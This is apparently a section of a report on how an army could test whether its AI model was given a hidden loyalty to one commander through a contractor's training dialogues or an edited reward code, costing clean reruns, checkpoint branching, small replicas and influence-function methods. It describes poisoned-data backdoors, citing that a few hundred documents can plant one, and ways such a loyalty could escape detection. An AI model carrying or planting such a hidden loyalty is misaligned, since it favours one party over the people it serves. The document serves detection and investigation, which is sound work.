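In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. Each run used 256 NVIDIA A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 processor-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rental price of $1.94 an hour for an A100 in November 2026, so one run would cost about $30,000 and all ten about $300,000. But each model was trained on only 210 billion tokens. At the same speed and rental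 price, a run on the 5.9 trillion tokens used in the longest Olmo 3 pretraining would cost about $830,000.

Estimates for leading models are much higher and less certain. The research group Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of their final training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the group's database to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives the same range for leading models in 2026 and projects $1 billion to $3 billion for those of late 2027. A scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), estimates that a leading run already costs roughly $1.5 billion in 2026.

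A rerun at least avoids the cost of developing the training recipe. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

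Companies rarely disclose what they spend on post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* gives the closest estimate. It puts the cost of bringing an open base model to the level of the previous generation of leading models in the tens of millions of dollars, and falling. A leading developer may well spend more on its own models.

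The table multiplies these figures by the run counts from the earlier calculations, using $20 million for "tens of millions" and $500 million for "hundreds of millions". The last column shows how many clean reruns would bring the upper bound on the clean-run rate below 5% if none of them were loyal.

| What the developers repeat | One run | Three arms of three | Three arms of five | 59 clean reruns |
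|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens | $30,000 | $270,000 | $445,000 | $1.7 million |
| Post-training of a large open model | $20 million | $180 million | $300 million | $1.2 billion |
| All training of a leading model, lower estimate | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $30 billion |
| All training of a leading model, higher estimate | $1.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $89 billion |

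At the lower estimate, three arms of five runs each would cost one and a half times what OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024. A developer might do this once for a serious accusation, but not routinely.

Investigators who know how many arithmetic operations a stage took can work out its price with the formula that Denain and Wu use:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

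Utilisation is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that the training achieves. A stage of 10²⁴ operations on H100 processors, which Sarı prices at $3.92 an hour, costs about $4.4 million at 25% utilisation and about $11 million at 10%. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because the model spends much of the time writing answers. Repeating the stage that used the army's edited reward code could therefore account for a larger share of the cost than of the operations.

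Testing is cheap compared with retraining, so cutting it saves little. Madaan and colleagues needed 28 processor-hours, or about $54 at today's price, to test one model on 13 benchmarks. They also tried a published method that replaces a whole benchmark with 100 selected questions. On a set of school science questions, this raised the standard deviation between seeds from 0.80 to 1.80 points. The number of runs needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so saving a few dollars on questions would mean paying for about five times as many training runs.

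### Delay, staff and secrecy

Fifteen runs like those of Madaan and colleagues would take about 37 days if done one after another. A leading model's pretraining takes weeks or months, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). If one run needs two months and the developer's whole cluster, fifteen would take two and a half years. The developer may not be able to rent enough extra processors to shorten that. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings in early November.

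Epoch AI estimates that staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4. Much of that was for research, which a rerun does not repeat, but someone still has to get old code working on current machines. Applying a finished post-training recipe properly also includes training with several random seeds, evaluating the results carefully and dealing with engineering problems, according to an appendix in a book published by Manning.

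If the army's exercise records are classified, the developers can't train on rented public machines, and everyone who handles the data or grades the disputes needs a clearance. The army could ease these restrictions by having the developers deliver finished models under code names and running the staged disputes on its own network. This would also keep the graders independent.

During the test, the army has to withdraw the model, go back to an older one, or keep it in service but bar it from any matter on which two headquarters disagree. It will probably want a replacement anyway. If a clean rerun produces an impartial model, that model could be the replacement, and part of the test would cost nothing extra. But if the developers also rewrite the ambiguous instruction about "the lawful commander" for the replacement, they have changed two things at once, and the model no longer counts as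 a clean rerun.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

The simplest way for the army to save money is to resume from the last checkpoint before the suspect ingredient entered training. The later the ingredient entered, the more this saves. By the table's figures, repeating only post-training fifteen times costs $300 million, while repeating all of training fifteen times costs at least $7.5 billion.

A rerun requires the developers to have saved everything the training depends on. Common training algorithms set the size of each step from running averages of earlier updates, so restarting partway through a stage needs those averages as well as the weights. If the developers saved only the weights, they should restart at the beginning of a stage, where the averages usually start afresh.

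Branched reruns all resume from one checkpoint, so they share a single pretraining run and understate how much the recipe's models can differ. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the pretraining run affected jailbreak success more than the seed of the safety training did. If loyalty varied the same way, branched reruns would show about 37% of the variance between complete runs of the recipe, or about 61% of the standard deviation. The study gives little reason to think that this depends on the particular safety examples, since sharing a pretraining run made almost exactly the same difference when the researchers replaced them with other public ones.

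The narrower spread lets the disciplinary board see the effect of the dialogues on this model with fewer reruns, but it could mislead a developer planning a successor.

All the arms should also branch from exactly the same checkpoint. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which copies of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of their tokens refused different requests after identical safety training.

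Branching too late is the more dangerous error, because a loyalty already present in the checkpoint could survive every clean rerun.

### Small copies of the recipe

The developers can instead repeat the whole recipe with a smaller model and less data. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that cost under $5,090 to train from scratch on consumer graphics cards. Training took about 22,500 card-hours, which would cost about $16,000 at the median rental price of $0.72 an hour that Sarı gives for the same card. Fifteen such runs would cost between $76,000 and $243,000. Unlike branched reruns, each would have its own pretraining run.

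Testing with a small model assumes that it would develop the loyalty if a large one did. This may not hold. Emergent misalignment from insecure code, for example, appeared consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A small model may also be unable to follow a dispute between two headquarters, in which case it would score about 50% and look impartial.

Madaan and colleagues saw something similar with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Their 7-billion-parameter models scored 25.9% when they had to choose a letter, barely better than guessing. When the researchers removed the list of options and checked which answer the models gave the highest probability, the same models scored 37.5%. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, suddenly improved at choosing letters after about 800 billion tokens. The usual test did not detect the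 knowledge that was there earlier. The army could likewise give small models simpler exercises, such as completing the sentence that says whose order a unit should follow.

Shrinking the data might also hide a planted loyalty. If the developers cut everything to a tenth, they also cut the contractor's dialogues to a tenth, which might be too few to produce a loyalty that the full set did produce. In the Anthropic research on backdoors, 250 documents were enough to plant one at every model size tested, which suggests that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share. The developers could run one version that keeps the dialogues' share of the data and another that keeps their number.

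Small copies are informative only if the small full reruns turn out loyal, which makes the small clean reruns a useful comparison. Otherwise, the investigators learn nothing about the contractor, however impartial the clean reruns are.

### Estimating removal from gradients

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without any retraining. The idea is to ask how the best weights would shift if one example counted slightly less, and to extend that slight shift to complete removal. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out the derivation, which leads to:

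change in *f* after removing *z* ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the measurement on the finished model, *N* is the number of training examples and *L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the example *z*. The symbol ∇ means a gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. *H* is the Hessian, which records how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into how far the weights would move if the example were removed.

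For example, suppose a model has a single weight, fitted to ten numbers that average 5, one of which is 14. The loss on each number is half the squared distance from the weight. The best weight is 5, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will change the weight by −0.9. The actual change is −1, because the other nine numbers average 4.

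The estimate is close because this problem has one best answer and the fitting reached it. Bae and colleagues point out that neural networks violate both conditions. The formula also leaves out when an example appeared in training. If a model trained on one dataset and then another, the formula treats the final weights as the best for both, though the model may have forgotten part of the first. The army's model was trained on the contractor's dialogues and then with reinforcement learning, so this limitation applies to it.

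Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as steady within each. In their experiments, it used six checkpoints and predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially when training had several stages.

These methods usually score a batch by adding up the scores of its examples, so they could miss a batch that caused the loyalty. If any half of the 5,000 dialogues would have produced the loyalty, removing one dialogue has little or no effect, and the sum of 5,000 such effects may be tiny too. The methods also don't cover the edit to the reward code, since it is not a training example.

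The opposite error is to flag harmless text because it resembles the test question. Kowal and colleagues review evidence that influence functions often rank examples that share words with the question above those that share its meaning. Any dialogue that names the general might therefore rank highly, regardless of what the model learned from it. They instead measure each example's influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait. A simpler screen, the vector filter, scores each example by how strongly it activates that direction.

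The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time needed to invert the Hessian. The filter did well when the bad examples resembled the test, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to school mathematics problems and the trait was "evil".

### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method from Ilyas and Engstrom, also calculates the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, but it does so through the actual training run. It starts with the finished model and works backwards. At each step it reloads the weights and the batch of examples, then calculates how the final measurement would have changed if each example had counted slightly more or less at that step. Adding up these contributions gives the exact slope for every example, without assuming that training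 reached a unique best answer.

MAGIC predicted the results of real retraining about as well for a language model as it had for an image classifier. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by training a small set of added weights. When they removed random 1% portions of the data, their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the model's actual loss on exam questions, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they increased the portion removed to as much as 20%, because a slope describes small changes better than large ones. Removing the contractor's batch could be a large change, and the batch is not a random portion of the data.

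In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as the training run for each measurement. Predicting 400 exercises separately would take as much compute as 1,200 to 2,000 runs. The investigators could instead average the exercises into one score and make only one measurement, provided that the score varies smoothly with the weights. They could use the probability the model gives to an order that favours the general, but not a grader's verdict.

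With the same amount of computing, however, the developers could do three to five real clean reruns, so MAGIC is a poor choice for testing one named suspect. But a single MAGIC calculation covers every example, so the investigators can compare the contractor's batch with thousands of other batches of the same size without doing thousands of control-removal reruns. They might also find a suspect nobody had named.

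The method requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data produces a proportionate change in the result. Many ordinary training procedures are not smooth, and making one smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often avoid this problem by treating the first few hundred steps as fixed, but the calculation then leaves out the examples in those steps. The method is less likely to work for reinforcement learning, given how far runs diverged after a 2% difference in one update.

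### What it takes to check an estimate

Influence functions estimate how removing training data would change a model, without retraining it. Anyone who relies on these estimates needs to know how often they are right, and checking that requires retraining. *LoRIF* compresses the gradients that influence functions need, so that investigators can store them and reuse them for many questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut storage from about 1,640 to 81 gibibytes and the time to answer 1,000 questions from 782 to 36 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy.

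To test the method against real removals, the researchers took 1,024 Wikipedia passages and picked 50 at random. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) once on all the passages and once with each of the 50 left out in turn, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.40, versus 0.36 for an older method. If the effects roughly follow bell curves, the method would put two passages in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

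Even that figure may overstate how well the method would work for the army, because the researchers averaged both the estimates and the measured effects over all 50 seeds, and the army has only one model.

*LoRIF* found it infeasible to retrain its larger models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, on many subsets of the data. It instead trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and checked whether the expected answer became more likely. This measures the effect of adding an example at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start. Bae and colleagues did retrain, using 100 subsets of the data with 5 to 100 repeats of each, so a single comparison took 500 to 10,000 runs.

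As a more modest check, the army's investigators can, before each batch of reruns, write down the loyalty score that the estimate predicts for every arm, then compare those predictions with the results.

### An order of work for the army

The order below is the author's own reasoning, not an established procedure. The cheapest steps come first, and the army uses each result to decide whether it needs the next step. The order assumes that the investigators have already secured the records and chosen their measure.

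1. **Score the checkpoints that already exist.** The developers put each one through the exercises, after a little neutral training where it needs it. If the base model is impartial and the fine-tuned model is loyal, the loyalty entered during fine-tuning, and the reruns can branch from the base model. This costs little more than the testing.

2. **Screen the training data.** A vector filter and an influence method can each rank all the fine-tuning examples. The investigators read the top of both lists for suspects outside the contractor's batch. A high rank is a reason to look into an example's source, and a low rank clears nobody.

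3. **Try small copies if they are affordable.** These can expose mistakes in the rebuilt recipe before anyone pays for larger runs. The investigators should drop them if the small full reruns aren't loyal.

4. **Run three branched reruns in each of three arms.** The clean arm leaves out both the dialogues and the reward-code edit. If the full reruns are not loyal, the developers should find out why before they pay for more clean ones. If only the clean arm loses the loyalty, the developers add at least two runs per arm, then five runs without the dialogues alone and five without the edit alone.

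5. **Retrain from the beginning only if the loyalty may predate the branch.** The base model may have scored as loyal in the first step, or the clean reruns may have stayed loyal after a removal that the records show to be complete. Even then, the developers should first try branching from earlier pretraining checkpoints.

Suppose that repeating the army model's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning takes 20,000 H100-hours, or about $78,000. The first nine branched reruns would cost about $710,000, fifteen about $1.2 million, and all twenty-five about $2 million. The investigators should decide in advance how they will use the first nine. If they might announce a verdict after three runs per arm and again after five, they have two chances to be misled by random variation. It is safer to use the first nine only to measure the spread and decide whether to continue.

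The developer may also want to know whether its next model will have the same loyalty. Branched reruns cannot show this, but the developer can put the next model through the staged disputes before the army receives it. This requires no extra pretraining run, because the developer will pretrain that model anyway.
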